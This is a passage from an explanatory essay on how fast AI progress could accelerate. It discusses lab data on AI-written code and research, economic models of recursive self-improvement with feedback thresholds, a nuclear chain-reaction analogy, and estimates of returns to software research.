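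P(fast) = 0.6 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q)

This gives 15% if q is 0.1, 30% if q is 0.4 and 50% if q is 0.8. Catch-up jumps can help us estimate the 60%, but they are little help in estimating q, which depends on whether general intelligence needs an idea that few people are pursuing. Byrnes thinks it likely does, and Christiano thinks that's unlikely.

### Is AI research itself a lagging domain?

AI research is a natural place to look for the next catch-up jump, because people have done almost all of it so far, with specialised tools, and language models are now bringing a general method to the field. A jump there could also speed up everything else in AI.

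Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models had written over 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the September figures.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

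That month, more than 20 researchers published a paper on where this might lead. They included the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports that, according to the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months.

A rapid change in these shares doesn't show that AI research was lagging. AI companies build the models and do the research, so they can try a new model on their own work almost at once. In the earlier example of delay, each year of waiting added three years of progress to the jump. At that rate, if a laboratory waits only two weeks to try a new model, the jump equals about six weeks of progress.

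The jump could be much bigger if models were kept out of research while they continued to improve. Under the same assumptions, a lab that barred its best models from its own research for a year, perhaps for security reasons, would gain three years of progress on the day it let them in. Christiano similarly thought in 2021 that a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to let AI speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

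### When AI speeds up its own improvement

AI research also differs from Go and vision because better AI can help build even better AI. AI Impacts was unconvinced by this argument, since feedback loops are common and rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else. But it said the case could be strong if quantitative models of the relationships involved implied very fast growth, and economists have since built models of those relationships.

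Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. Their main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, equivalent to efficiency doubling roughly every nine months.

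In their basic model, efficiency affects further progress in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and higher efficiency gives researchers more capable AI to help them. The model combines the two effects like this:

total feedback = a + b × c

All three terms are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The term a is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if the total is above 1, but slows if it is below 1 unless people add researchers or computers.

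Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total is then 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency reduces its growth rate by about 7%. If b rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%. Progress is then self-sustaining, though almost nobody would notice the difference at first.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which AI research can enter a self-amplifying phase before any acceleration is visible and can also advance rapidly without being in one. Smooth past progress is therefore weak evidence that AI research is far from that phase.

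Yudkowsky made a related point with nuclear reactors, where a tiny change in design can decide whether a chain reaction dies out or grows enormously. The outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If that number is 0.999, a population of 1,000 neutrons falls to practically none after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, the population grows to about 22 million.

But that enormous difference takes many generations to develop. After 100 generations, there are about 905 neutrons in the first case and 1,105 in the second. Neutron generations last a fraction of a second, while a new generation of AI models takes months. So crossing the threshold by a small margin would not cause a sudden takeoff unless the feedback also got much stronger or the generations much shorter.

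Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how strong the feedback is now. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, productivity would multiply by 2.4 at 9% per point, compared with 4 at 15%.

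They conclude that AI research has probably not reached the threshold, but that the 9% has been rising and could soon pass 15%. They describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope, and the reports of how much AI helps could be too high or too low. Acceleration could also stop again if research ran short of something AI can't supply, such as computing power for experiments, good data or human judgement about what to try. AI might also become much better at improving its own training without getting much better at other work.

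Older AI records offer some evidence on whether software research can sustain acceleration. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, growth would accelerate when this number was above 1. They found 0.83 for computer chess, which had the best data, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1. Their central estimates for computer vision, SAT solvers, linear programming and reinforcement learning were mostly above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

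These estimates of returns to research are more direct evidence about self-improvement than catch-up jumps are, because a catch-up jump doesn't necessarily make the next advance easier. A field with no jumps could still have high returns to research.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that AI research as a whole can be self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is, because organisations benefit from one another's improvements. A company could therefore correctly report that its own research was not self-amplifying when the industry's already was.

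The data that AI labs have published can't settle this. Claude could write nearly all of Anthropic's code without making research much faster if experiments or decisions took up most of the time. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They also ask how companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models.
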